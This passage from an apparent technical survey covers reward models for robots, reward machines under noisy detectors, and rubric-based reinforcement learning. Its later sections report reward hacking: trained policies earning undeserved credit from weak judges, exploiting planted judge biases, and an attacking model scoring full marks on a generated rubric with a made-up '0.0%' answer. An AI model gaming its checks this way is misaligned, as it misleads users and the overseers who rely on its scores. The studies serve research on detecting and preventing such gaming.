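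The two reward models also seem to have differed in label quality. People marked the stages for SARM, while earlier methods commonly use elapsed time as a substitute for progress. Chen and colleagues point out that, under time-based labels, the same fully flattened shirt can count as anywhere from 20% to 80% finished, and they blame such labels for the baselines' weakness. A single score trained on better labels might have closed some of the gap.

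Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, provide a more closely matched test. Their model receives a written list of K subtasks, identifies the current one and estimates its progress p, between 0 and 1. If k subtasks come before it, total progress is (k + p)/K. For example, if building a model aeroplane takes nine subtasks and the robot has finished six and half of the seventh, total progress is 6.5/9, or about 72%. If the robot then drops the screw it was inserting, progress falls to 6/9. A single network produces both outputs, but an explicit rule combines them.

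The table compares this composed estimate with a direct estimate of total progress from the same underlying model. Errors are measured in subtasks.

| Model and task | Recordings used for adaptation | Error, direct | Error, composed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, aeroplane | 15 | 0.462 | 0.382 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, aeroplane | 100 | 0.359 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, car | none | 4.541 | 3.068 |
| GPT-6 Astra, car | none | 1.578 | 0.524 |

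Composition helped in every row, including for a frontier model. The aeroplane rows are the fairest comparison because both versions had learned from the same examples how the researchers measure progress. In those rows, composition reduced error by 17% with 15 recordings and 13% with 100. GPT-6 gained much more, perhaps partly because a particular scale of progress is hard to guess without examples.

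Most of the remaining difficulty lay in choosing the right subtask. On the car task, Grana without adaptation chose correctly 69% of the time and had an error of 1.380. When it used GPT-6's choices, which were right 87% of the time, its error fell to 0.494.

Stages did not always help. Cao and colleagues also adapted SARM and RoboMeter, a general model that predicts a single progress score, to five long tasks with 15 recordings each. RoboMeter had the lower error on all five. On the two tasks where they also tried 100 recordings, SARM was very slightly better with the larger set. SARM has to learn a new stage classifier for each task, so its structure adds to what it must learn as well as reducing it.

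To be reusable, a learned part needs an interface that fits the next task as well as a name. Grana takes its subtasks as ordinary descriptions, so developers can apply the entire model to a new list of subtasks. Training it first on 200 mostly short tasks reduced its later error on the aeroplane and car by 16% to 28%. SARM2, SARM's successor, has a fixed vocabulary of actions that people had to match to the new task by hand. Earlier training helped SARM2 when it had 15 recordings of the new task but made it slightly worse when it had 100.

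None of these experiments trained robot policies on both the direct and composed versions of the same model. In small trials, Grana's rewards did produce better policies than competing reward models. For example, the policy trained with Grana's rewards inserted a star in 13 of 20 attempts, compared with 10 for the best competitor. But that task has only one subtask, so the composition formula returns p unchanged, and any advantage there must come from better training data or the choice of model.

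### Temporal logic over video

Video seems well suited to temporal rules, since a detector can label each frame and a formula can check the order of the labels. Several systems, including *NeuS-QA* (2025), use temporal logic to answer questions about long videos. Goel, Sharan and colleagues (2026) write in *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* that all earlier systems of this kind used the logic to assemble evidence for an answer, never as a training signal.

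Their own system, VSeek, comes closer. It trains a model to search a video for relevant clips. Another language model turns each question and its correct answer into a temporal formula, and a detector checks whether the retrieved clips show the objects and actions that the formula names. The reward is

0.7 × (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) + 0.3 × (share of named items found).

Goel and colleagues deliberately made the reward ignore the temporal operators, because a sensible search may find a later event before an earlier one. In one of their examples, the question is what topping a woman adds after she pours hot water and spoons yogurt into a bowl. The formula contains four items: the woman, the pouring, the spooning and the strawberries. A model that finds three of them, in any order, and answers correctly earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925.

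The formula is a poor translation of the question. Under the usual definitions, it requires the woman to pour and spoon at the same time in the first frame, and it allows the strawberries to appear in that frame too. This error does not affect the reward, which uses only the list of items, but for the same reason the experiment cannot show whether temporal structure helps. VSeek answered up to 8% more questions correctly on the first attempt than the base models did, which is evidence that search and a checklist help.

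### When the true reward is itself a machine

In both main studies, the experimenters defined success with a reward machine that reads true labels. They gave the method under test a machine over the same vocabulary. In the main comparisons this was the correct machine, so the method's reward could be wrong only if its detectors made mistakes. The benchmarks therefore exclude the possibility that the vocabulary omits something important, which is one of the three claims in the relocation objection.

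A robot completes Cube-in-Drawer by putting the cube in the drawer, even if it scrapes the cube across the table on the way or slams the window afterward. A person comparing videos might well prefer a gentler robot, and a single reward model trained on such comparisons could learn that preference. This would not improve its benchmark score, because the labels do not record the difference.

The choice of tasks also favours reward machines in another way. "Red before blue before green" is an exact requirement that a designer can write in one line, much like the office's payment rule, so learning it from examples only recovers a rule that somebody already knew. Neither study includes a task like the honesty rule, where the outcome depends almost entirely on one contested judgement and people have no simulator to give them the answer.

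The robot studies share the problem to some extent. Cao and colleagues calculate the correct progress value with the same formula, (k + p)/K, that their model uses for its predictions. Chen and colleagues discarded any recording that lacked the full sequence of stages in their annotation guide, so a recording of a shirt folded well in another way would not have been in the reward model's training data.

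The success rates of the robot policies are an exception, because whether a real shirt ends up neatly folded doesn't depend on how a reward model divides the task. Trials like these could in principle show that stages capture what people want. However, the existing trials compare reward models that also differ in their labels or earlier training, and they rest on 12 to 20 attempts per condition.

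## How detector errors pass through a reward machine

In GeoGrid, the vision-language model that Parac and Ardon used labelled 99.6% of predicates correctly, so those results show little about the effect of detector errors. One wrong label can affect the rest of an episode, because a reward machine's state depends on every label so far. Suppose the office agent asks for approval, gets it, pays the invoice and closes the case, but the detector misses the approval. The machine stays in *waiting*. The correct label *paid* then moves it to *failed*, and the agent earns −1 despite doing everything right. If the detector instead reports a false *approved*, the machine moves to *cleared*, and the agent can then earn +1 for a payment that nobody authorised.

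### Small error rates in long episodes

"Always" rules are especially sensitive to false alarms, because a single one is enough to break them. If the *misleading* detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

The machine therefore reports a violation in about 63% of the episodes in which the agent misled nobody. Reducing that to 5% would require a detector that wrongly flags only about one harmless step in 2,000. Developers who test the detector on single messages and find it 99% accurate might not expect so many false reports.

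Detector errors do less damage here when they cluster. If all the false alarms come from wording that one client insists on, the same number of false alarms falls in fewer episodes. In the extreme case, where the detector flags either every step of an episode or none, only 1% of episodes get the wrong verdict. The testing bound for redundant checks required errors to be independent, but here independence increases the number of episodes with a wrong verdict.

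Designers can soften the effect of a single error by tracking probabilities instead of firm labels, but then correlated errors become the problem. In their 2024 paper on noisy environments, Li and colleagues give the example of a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and it gives one cell a 0.3 chance of containing gold. After one dig there, the probability that the robot has gold is 0.3. If it treats a second dig in the same cell as an independent chance, its estimate rises to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. After k digs the estimate is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.97 for ten digs. The correct figure is still 0.3, because the cell either contains gold or doesn't, and the robot has learned nothing since the first dig. An office detector that reread the same ambiguous report at every step would push the estimated probability of a violation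 towards certainty in the same way.

### Three ways to track the machine's state

Li and colleagues split the agent into an estimator, which infers the reward machine's state from what the agent has observed, and a policy, which uses that estimate and the history to choose actions. They compare three estimators.

- *Hard labels.* The detector gives a yes or no for each predicate, and the machine moves as if every answer were true. They call this the naive method.
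- *Independent belief updating.* The detector gives probabilities, and the estimator keeps a probability for each machine state.
- *Direct prediction.* One learned model reads the history and outputs a probability for each machine state. They call this temporal dependency modelling.

If bₜ(u) is the probability of machine state u at step t, independent belief updating computes

bₜ(u) = Σ bₜ₋₁(u′) · P(σ),

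where P(σ) is the detector's probability for the label σ, and the sum covers every pair of a previous state u′ and a label σ that leads to u. The formula treats each step's label as new evidence, which is the mistake in the mining example. Li and colleagues warn on a poster about the work that the resulting estimate "can get arbitrarily bad over time".

The formula also cannot use later evidence to correct an earlier update. Suppose an unclear message leaves a 50% probability on *failed*, and the next observation proves that the message was honest. *Failed* has no outgoing transitions, so the formula can never lower its probability below 50%. Li and colleagues prove that when the agent sees only part of its environment, neither hard labels nor independent updating can always recover the correct probabilities, even with an ideal detector, whereas direct prediction can. When the agent sees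 everything, all three methods can be exact.

Their experiments used the mining task and three harder worlds:

- In Traffic Light, the forward-looking car from the earlier red-light example must fetch a package and return home. The penalty for crossing on red comes only when it gets home.
- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves a house. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, and the robot can't tell which until it enters the kitchen.
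- In Colour Matching, a robot car reads the name of one of 18 colours, touches the pillar of that colour and then enters a portal.

For each of these three, a random policy produced 2,000 training episodes, totalling between 103,000 and 3.7 million steps. The true labelling function supplied the correct predicates and machine states for every step, and all three estimators learned from the same episodes. The table shows how the trained agents behaved.

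| World | Hard labels | Independent updating | Direct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | Digs once in a nearby pyrite cell, then goes to the depot | Digs repeatedly in the same cells | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Enters and finishes the chores | Wanders outside the kitchen and never finishes the chores | Enters and finishes the chores |
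| Colour Matching | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

With hard labels, the miner treats a cell with a 0.6 chance of gold as certain gold, although the cell actually contains pyrite. The car assumes it did not cross on red, because that is more likely.

In Kitchen, independent updating repeats the mining error. Each chore has a 1/3 chance of being done at the start, so after t steps outside the kitchen the estimator gives it a probability of 1 − (2/3)ᵗ. After ten steps, that is 98% for each chore, while the true chance that all three are done is still 1/27, or about 4%. The robot that uses hard labels succeeds here partly by luck. Because 1/3 is below one half, it assumes that no chore is done. That assumption is often wrong, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can check.

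Direct prediction learned about as fast as an oracle agent with the true labels, and ended with similar rewards in all four worlds. More data would probably not have fixed the other two methods. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the estimators on fresh data from the current policy, so the failures there came from what the agent could see and how each method combined its labels.

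A policy can sometimes work around a weak estimator. In Colour Matching, only direct prediction tracked the machine's state accurately on random trajectories. But uncertainty was greatest when the car was at the edge of the distance that counts as touching a pillar, so the trained cars could reduce it by driving closer.

All the agents received the true reward during training. A detector's errors could therefore give the policy a wrong picture of its progress, but they could not change its reward, so the policy could not gain reward by seeking them out. Nobody could supply a true reward for the honesty rule, so the detector for *misleading* would also have to compute the reward. Its errors would then affect both the policy's picture of its progress and its reward.

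### What the most accurate method gives up

Small detectors can be tested separately and reused, and direct prediction loses some of both advantages. Its model outputs the states of one particular machine, so a different machine needs a different model. Li and colleagues call this the method's main limitation, and add that some transitions may be too rare in the data for the model to learn.

With direct prediction, even a small edit to the rule would require retraining the state model. Blocking double payments in the office machine took one new transition, but engineers would also have to train the state model on recordings that include double payments. They could still test the model by comparing its predictions with true machine states, but they couldn't tell from a wrong prediction which predicate the model had misread.

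This partly supports the critics, because the most reliable way to handle noisy labels in these experiments was to train one model on whole histories, much as one would train a single reward model. The explicit machine was still useful because it defined what the model had to predict, and its rule stayed readable. If people have labelled the predicates in a set of recordings, those labels can also be reused, even if the model can't, because software can use them to compute the correct states for any new machine over the same vocabulary.

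A recurrent policy with no estimate of the machine's state made little progress in any of the deep-learning worlds. This is some evidence that structure helps, but the comparison was uneven because the policy learned only from rewards, without the 2,000 labelled episodes.

One compromise is to estimate each predicate first and then combine those estimates with the history to predict the machine's state. The direct-prediction model did this for Colour Matching, and Li and colleagues found that it worked well with limited data because the model could also learn from the predicate labels. Developers could test and perhaps reuse the first stage, and would need to retrain only the second for a new rule.

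General-purpose models sharpen the trade-off because hard labels and independent updating can use them immediately, while direct prediction needs a model that can predict the states of the particular reward machine. On Traffic Light, GPT-4o had no task-specific training but labelled predicates almost as usefully as a detector trained on true labels.

### Using error rates and known constraints

Parac and Ardon's RM-VLM system keeps the separate detectors and tries to improve the update. It uses each detector's error rates along with facts about which labels make sense in each machine state, for example that every object in GeoGrid has both a colour and a shape.

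Parac and Ardon work through a case in which the agent must reach a red object. Each detector catches 90% of true cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the others. The detectors report "red" but no shape. There are two main explanations. The agent may be on one of the 58 empty cells out of 64, with one false alarm and four correct negatives:

(58/64) × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.037.

Or it may be on one of the two red objects, where the detectors noticed the colour but missed the shape:

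(2/64) × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.002.

The first is far more likely, so the system still assigns a probability of about 94% to the agent not having reached a red object. With hard labels, it would have marked the task complete. If the detectors output "red" and "circle" together, the probability of success rises to 84%.

At each step the agent receives the change in the expected total reward so far, calculated from the same probabilities. If the probability of *failed* in the office machine rose from 10% to 40%, the agent would receive −0.3. If later labels made failure less likely again, it would get some of that back. Unlike simple independent updating, this method can revise its estimate, because a machine state loses probability when later labels do not fit it.

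To test the method, Parac and Ardon flipped each true label with a fixed probability in the GeoGrid tasks Logic (all six objects) and Safety (no triangles). The second column shows how often the flips put a machine with hard labels into a wrong state, and the others show success rates.

| Task and flip rate | Episodes with a wrong state | Hard labels | Independent updating | RM-VLM's update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
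| Logic, 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Logic, 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| Logic, 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |
| Safety, 0.5% | 11% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Safety, 2% | 37% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Safety, 5% | 64% | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.79 |

With hard labels on Logic, success at the two lower rates is almost exactly the share of episodes in which the machine's state stayed correct. Using detectors that are 98% accurate therefore reduces successes by nearly half.

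The GeoGrid recordings average about 47 steps, with five labels per step. At a flip rate of 2%, about 99% of episodes of that length would contain at least one wrong label, yet fewer than half of the Logic episodes ended up with a wrong state. A label that matches no transition out of the machine's current state has no effect, so the machine filters out many errors but carries others forward.

RM-VLM's update also needs reasonable estimates of the error rates. On Logic, assuming half the true rate did no harm. Assuming double the true rate lowered success by only 0.02 when the true rate was 2%, but reduced it to zero when the true rate was 5%, because the probabilities became too spread out for the policy to learn from.

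The test favours this update because the random flips were independent, as the update assumes. A real vision model that misjudges a window from one camera angle will probably misjudge it again in the next frame, and RM-VLM, like the mining robot, would count the second mistake as new evidence.

### A weak detector in the robot tasks

The robot tasks used the vision-language model's actual labels, so their results reflect any correlations in its errors. The last column of this table shows the results with true labels instead.

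| Robot task | Hard labels | Independent updating | RM-VLM's update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close+Lock | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Cube-in-Drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Cube+Window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

On three of the four tasks, RM-VLM did as well with the model's labels as with true ones. Part of its lead over the other two methods may come from its reward machines, which had states that the other methods' machines lacked, for steps such as unlocking the drawer. With these extra states, a false "drawer open" label could not complete the task too early.

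Close+Lock is the exception. Parac and Ardon traced the problem to recognising a closed drawer and a closed window, which only this task requires. The model's accuracy was at least 97% on the two locks and the cube, but only 74.6% on whether the drawer was open and 59.0% on whether the window was fully open. The window was not fully open in about 64% of frames, so a detector that always output "no" would have been more accurate.

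Separate detectors have a clear advantage here because an engineer can see from these figures to improve window detection first, perhaps by adding a sensor or a better camera angle. The overall judge in the same study did even worse on Close+Lock, and an engineer could not tell from its verdicts which part of the scene it got wrong.

However, the experiment replaced all the labels at once, so it shows that label errors caused the gap but not how much the window detector contributed. Replacing the labels one predicate at a time would show this. The same poor window detector also served the Open task, where the robot succeeded 98% of the time, so a detector's accuracy alone does not predict how much its errors will hurt performance. A different learning algorithm raised Close+Lock to 0.92 with the same labels, so the failure depended on how the policy learned as well as on the detector.

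The office probably could not correct its *misleading* detector in the same way. A false "drawer open" is easy to spot because the drawer was locked a moment earlier. But an agent can approve, pay and close in the same order whether or not its report is honest, so a false *misleading* conflicts with nothing in the log. The engineers could still measure the detector's error rates, but they have few constraints for catching individual mistakes.

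### Learning the machine from noisy labels

All these methods assume that somebody has written the correct machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which learns the machine even when the detectors make mistakes. Parać and colleagues extended it in 2026 to worlds with continuous motion.

Prob-IRM starts from the fact that even a good detector is often wrong about rare events. Suppose a coffee sensor catches 99% of visits to a coffee machine and gives a false alarm in 1% of other cells, and that 2 of the 108 cells in the grid have a coffee machine. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has really found coffee is

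(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

The method then works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the system records the probability of every predicate at each step.
2. From each recording, the system draws ten possible label sequences at random, according to those probabilities.
3. A logic-learning program searches for a machine that explains these sequences. It pays a cost for every rule in the machine and for every sequence that the machine gets wrong, so it can ignore a few odd sequences rather than add rules to fit them.
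4. The agent trains with the new machine. If the machine's predicted outcomes disagree too much with the real ones, the system learns a new machine and the policy starts again.

Step 4 requires reliable knowledge of how each episode ended. Parac and colleagues assume the system knows this with certainty, for example because a human supervisor judges whether the agent completed the task. Noisy labels are therefore tolerable only because the judgments of whole episodes are perfect. Developers with such judgments could also train a single reward model on them, but neither paper compares the two approaches.

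In the 2026 experiments, Prob-IRM mostly matched agents with a correct handwritten reward machine, though it took longer to train. An older method that treats every label as true did well on the grid tasks without noise but much worse with noise. A recurrent policy without a machine failed on the grid tasks and on the hardest continuous task, though it eventually solved an easier one.

In the 2024 version of the method, when every relevant sensor was noisy, training became slow and unreliable once a sensor's reports were right less than about 75% of the time. In the 2026 version, when reports were right 80% of the time, agents learned to visit three places in order, did somewhat worse with four and failed badly with five. Parac and colleagues explain that the chance of recording a successful episode without errors shrinks exponentially as the task grows. If each reported visit is genuine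 80% of the time, all five are genuine only about a third of the time.

When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, agents with a learned machine did better than agents with the correct one. The correct machine lets the agent finish in one step if it detects coffee and the office together. At every step there is a small chance that two false alarms trigger this shortcut, and over a long episode the chance builds up until the system ends the episode too early. This probability built up more slowly with the learned machine. With unreliable detectors, the rule that works best may therefore differ from the one the designer intended, so someone auditing a readable machine can't assume that it shows the designer's intent.

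A machine learned from recordings can also omit a requirement. Parac and colleagues describe a version of the coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only by passing the coffee machine. Prob-IRM is biased toward simple machines, so it would learn "reach the office" and leave out the coffee. If every payment in the office's recordings followed an approval, the simplest machine that fits them would not require approval, and it would reward an agent that later found a way to pay without approval. A person who writes the payment rule by hand includes that condition even if nobody has ever broken it.

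Prob-IRM uses independent belief updating, so it has the same problem as the mining robot. If the agent stays beside the coffee machine for two more steps and the sensor fires each time, its estimated probability of having found coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96, with no new information. Parac and colleagues found that this had little practical effect in their experiments. They mention direct prediction as a known remedy, but it needs perfect labels during training, and Prob-IRM is designed to work without them.

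## What happens when a policy is trained against many small checks

Li and colleagues' agents trained on the true reward, and the RM-VLM policies learned from fixed recordings, so neither had much chance to exploit detector errors. Rubric-based reinforcement learning lacks both protections, because the judge's verdicts determine the reward and training pushes the policy towards whichever new responses score highest.

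Training against rubrics therefore shows how learned detectors and an explicit combining rule behave under optimisation. It shows little about temporal rules, because a rubric usually scores one finished response, like a reward machine that runs for a single step.

### From verdicts to a reward

Each prompt has its own criteria, and criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The judge returns gₖ = 1 if the criterion holds for the response and 0 if it does not. Mahmoud and colleagues define the reward as

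R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|.

Suppose a rubric for the office agent's report gives 5 points for stating the amount, 3 for naming the manager who approved it, and −2 for any claim the invoice does not support. A report that states the amount, omits the manager and makes no unsupported claims earns a reward of (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7. If the judge wrongly decides that the report names the manager, the reward is 1.

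Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A wrong verdict therefore matters most when it changes a response's standing within its group. If four responses receive rewards of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the average is 0.55 and training reinforces the third. But if 0.1 of the third response's reward came from a wrong verdict, its reward should have been 0.5 and the average 0.525, so training should have discouraged it.

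### Errors by the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. In each domain, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then judged the same responses against the same criteria.

Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, asks how much of the reward that a policy has just learned to earn is undeserved. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate at check t is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

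E(t) = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N,

where N is 1 for a newly credited criterion, J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and the sums cover every criterion of 300 test prompts.

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rises from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rises from 63% to 75% |
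| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In an ordinary test, the weak medical judge agreed with the panel on five out of six criteria, which seemed tolerable. But by the end of training, the panel rejected nearly two thirds of the new credit the judge gave. The same problem appeared in larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rejection rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

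Part of the rise could come from how the exploitation rate is measured. Suppose random misjudgements add 40 points of new credit in every interval, while real improvement adds 60 points early in training and 20 points late. The exploitation rate then rises from 40% to 67% even though the judge makes no more mistakes. Other results show that this is not the whole explanation. With the weak medical judge, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's reward kept climbing. On HealthBench, a separate test with physician-written criteria, the same policy rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200 and then fell to 0.28. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.32 and stayed there.

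These figures also show that training against even a poor set of detectors improved the policy at first. As with single reward models, the difficulty is knowing when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal that doesn't require a judge. They had the policy write responses after seeing the rubric, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. As long as this difference shrinks, the policy is still learning to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's reward peaked.

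### How the judges go wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three types. The examples here apply their definitions to the office agent.

| Type of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The report must give the amount and the payment date, but gives only the amount |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The report must say that the price doubled, but mentions only a "revised amount" |
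| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The report must name the manager who approved the payment, but names the department |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Language models wrote and sorted the explanations, which might make the proportions look more alike than they are.

In 32.9% of all cases, the criterion required two or more things and the judge checked only some of them. Developers might fix this by asking the judge about each part separately and combining the answers in the formula, though the study did not test this. The explicit rule, rather than the learned judge, would then ensure that every part counts. This would not help with loose matching, and *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* warned that splitting criteria too literally can also degrade the signal.

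*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) provides direct evidence that judges give credit for content that is not there. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only remarks that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

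To measure how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini, the weaker judge, still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted only generic remarks, the two judges gave the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Deleting the required content therefore lowered GPT-4o-mini's awards by only 11 points more than deleting generic remarks did. Some deletions may have been incomplete, which would make the judges look worse than they are.

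Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the causal link by planting known faults. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Across two datasets and four such features, the policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the other two, they suspect the feature was too rare for the policy to discover.

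Policies began exploiting a fault sooner when the feature it rewarded was already more common in good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. A bonus of 0.5 is large, so real biases may take longer to exploit. But the pattern suggests that the most urgent blind spots in a *misleading* detector are the ones that ordinary good reports also trigger, such as a preference for a confident tone.

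The number of errors that remain with a strong judge is harder to estimate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per domain, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and fails. GPT-OSS-120B and each member of the panel scored about 80, while the weak judge scored about 75. The panel may therefore be wrong when it unanimously rejects one of the strong judge's credits, and some of the remaining 15–28% may be disagreements over borderline cases rather than clear errors.

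### Criteria that nobody wrote

In a second comparison, Mahmoud and colleagues used the same panel of judges with and without the rubric. They gave the panel pairs of medical answers, one from the policy trained with the strong judge and one from the same model before training. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of 500 prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers without the rubric on a scale from 1 to 7.

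| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The imbalance in these rubrics probably explains this, since 90.2% of their weight rewards including something. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The share of weight the policy earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on criteria that reward inclusion, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on criteria that check for truth or forbid something. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims but not a higher share of them, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

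These results are strong evidence that the rubric and the panel's general standard had diverged, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the untrained model. The judges "without a rubric" had a short general one. They had to rate conciseness and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. A patient who wants thorough information might judge the answers differently, and no people took part in this comparison.

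The reversal was also milder on HealthBench prompts. Excluding ties, a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model on 57% of them, compared with 82% of the original prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues say the smaller effects are consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced criteria. But those criteria cannot explain the judgements made without a rubric, because the policy never trained on them. A simpler explanation is that the policy's answers to HealthBench prompts were shorter, at about 3,400 characters.

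A stronger judge also reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. The fall under the weak judge therefore reflects both the judge's errors and the rubric's omissions, and the fall that remains under the strong judge is a better estimate of the omissions.

Mahmoud and colleagues state three limits of their study. Every judge in the training experiments is a language model, and the panel may share weaknesses with the judges it checks. They found a correlation between inclusion criteria and worse answers, but did not train on rebalanced rubrics to test whether the link is causal. They also trained only once per setting, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

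A written criterion can still lose its influence. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) tracked groups of criteria while training a chat model. The total score kept rising, but the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell, because irrelevant additions raised other scores by more than they lowered that one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this kind of trade-off to summing the criteria scores, which lets a medical model make up for a missed decision with unrequested advice.

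### Who writes the criteria

Experts can't write a rubric for every training prompt, so developers often have a language model do it. Zhang and colleagues compared model-written rubrics with experts' rubrics in RubricBench, the test in which judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with experts' criteria than with their own. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'.

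One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The expert's criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic under whatever rate the answer assumed, so they rewarded an answer that made up a 3% rate and penalised the one that asked. This is close to the office's honesty problem. A perfect judge would not have helped, because the model's criteria tested the wrong thing.

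More computation did not close the gap. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it used 32 generated rubrics per task instead of 4. Adding expert criteria did help, raising Gemini 3 Flash's score from 75.4% with two criteria to 85.3% with eight. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary tasks, because RubricBench consists of deliberately difficult pairs.

Accuracy levelled off at about 85% even with expert criteria, partly because the judges did not always follow them. In one case, a judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code snippet the rubric required, then preferred it anyway for its better explanation. A judge can override the rubric in this way only if it chooses the winner itself, rather than reporting verdicts to a fixed formula.

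In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for generated rubrics that reward dishonesty. Each task asks for a conclusion that the supplied evidence cannot support. In one, the user wants a single exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no prevention trials and only very uncertain evidence for hospital patients. A generated rubric gave full marks for the answer "0.0%" on prevention, on the grounds that no trials meant a probability of zero. An attacking model that could see the rubric gave that answer and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest explanation that the documents give no such probability scored 36.

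Across 150 tasks, the attacker found a dishonest answer that scored at least as well as the honest one for 8% of the rubrics from the best of eleven generators and 26% of those from the worst. On a harder set of 45 tasks, even the best generator's rubrics failed 36% of the time. Rubrics written from a certificate, a document that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim, never failed on this set. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on the setup of the model that checks for dishonesty. With one generator's rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, three different setups gave failure rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

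The zero failures show that written criteria can protect honesty, at least against this attacker. But someone had already worked out what honesty required in each task and written it into the certificate, and critics can fairly say this was the difficult part of the specification.

### Requiring evidence and dropping criteria at random

Some repairs keep the same list of requirements but make undeserved credit harder to earn. Fan and Yoon ask the judge to score each criterion on whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. They also rewrite loose criteria during training, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Compared with ordinary rubric training, accuracy on medical research questions rose by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points,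 depending on the model. The full method also changes the weights, the training prompts and part of the reward, so this gain is not due to stricter scoring alone.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the judge and the criteria unchanged, but leave a random subset of the criteria out of the reward at each training step. They score all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

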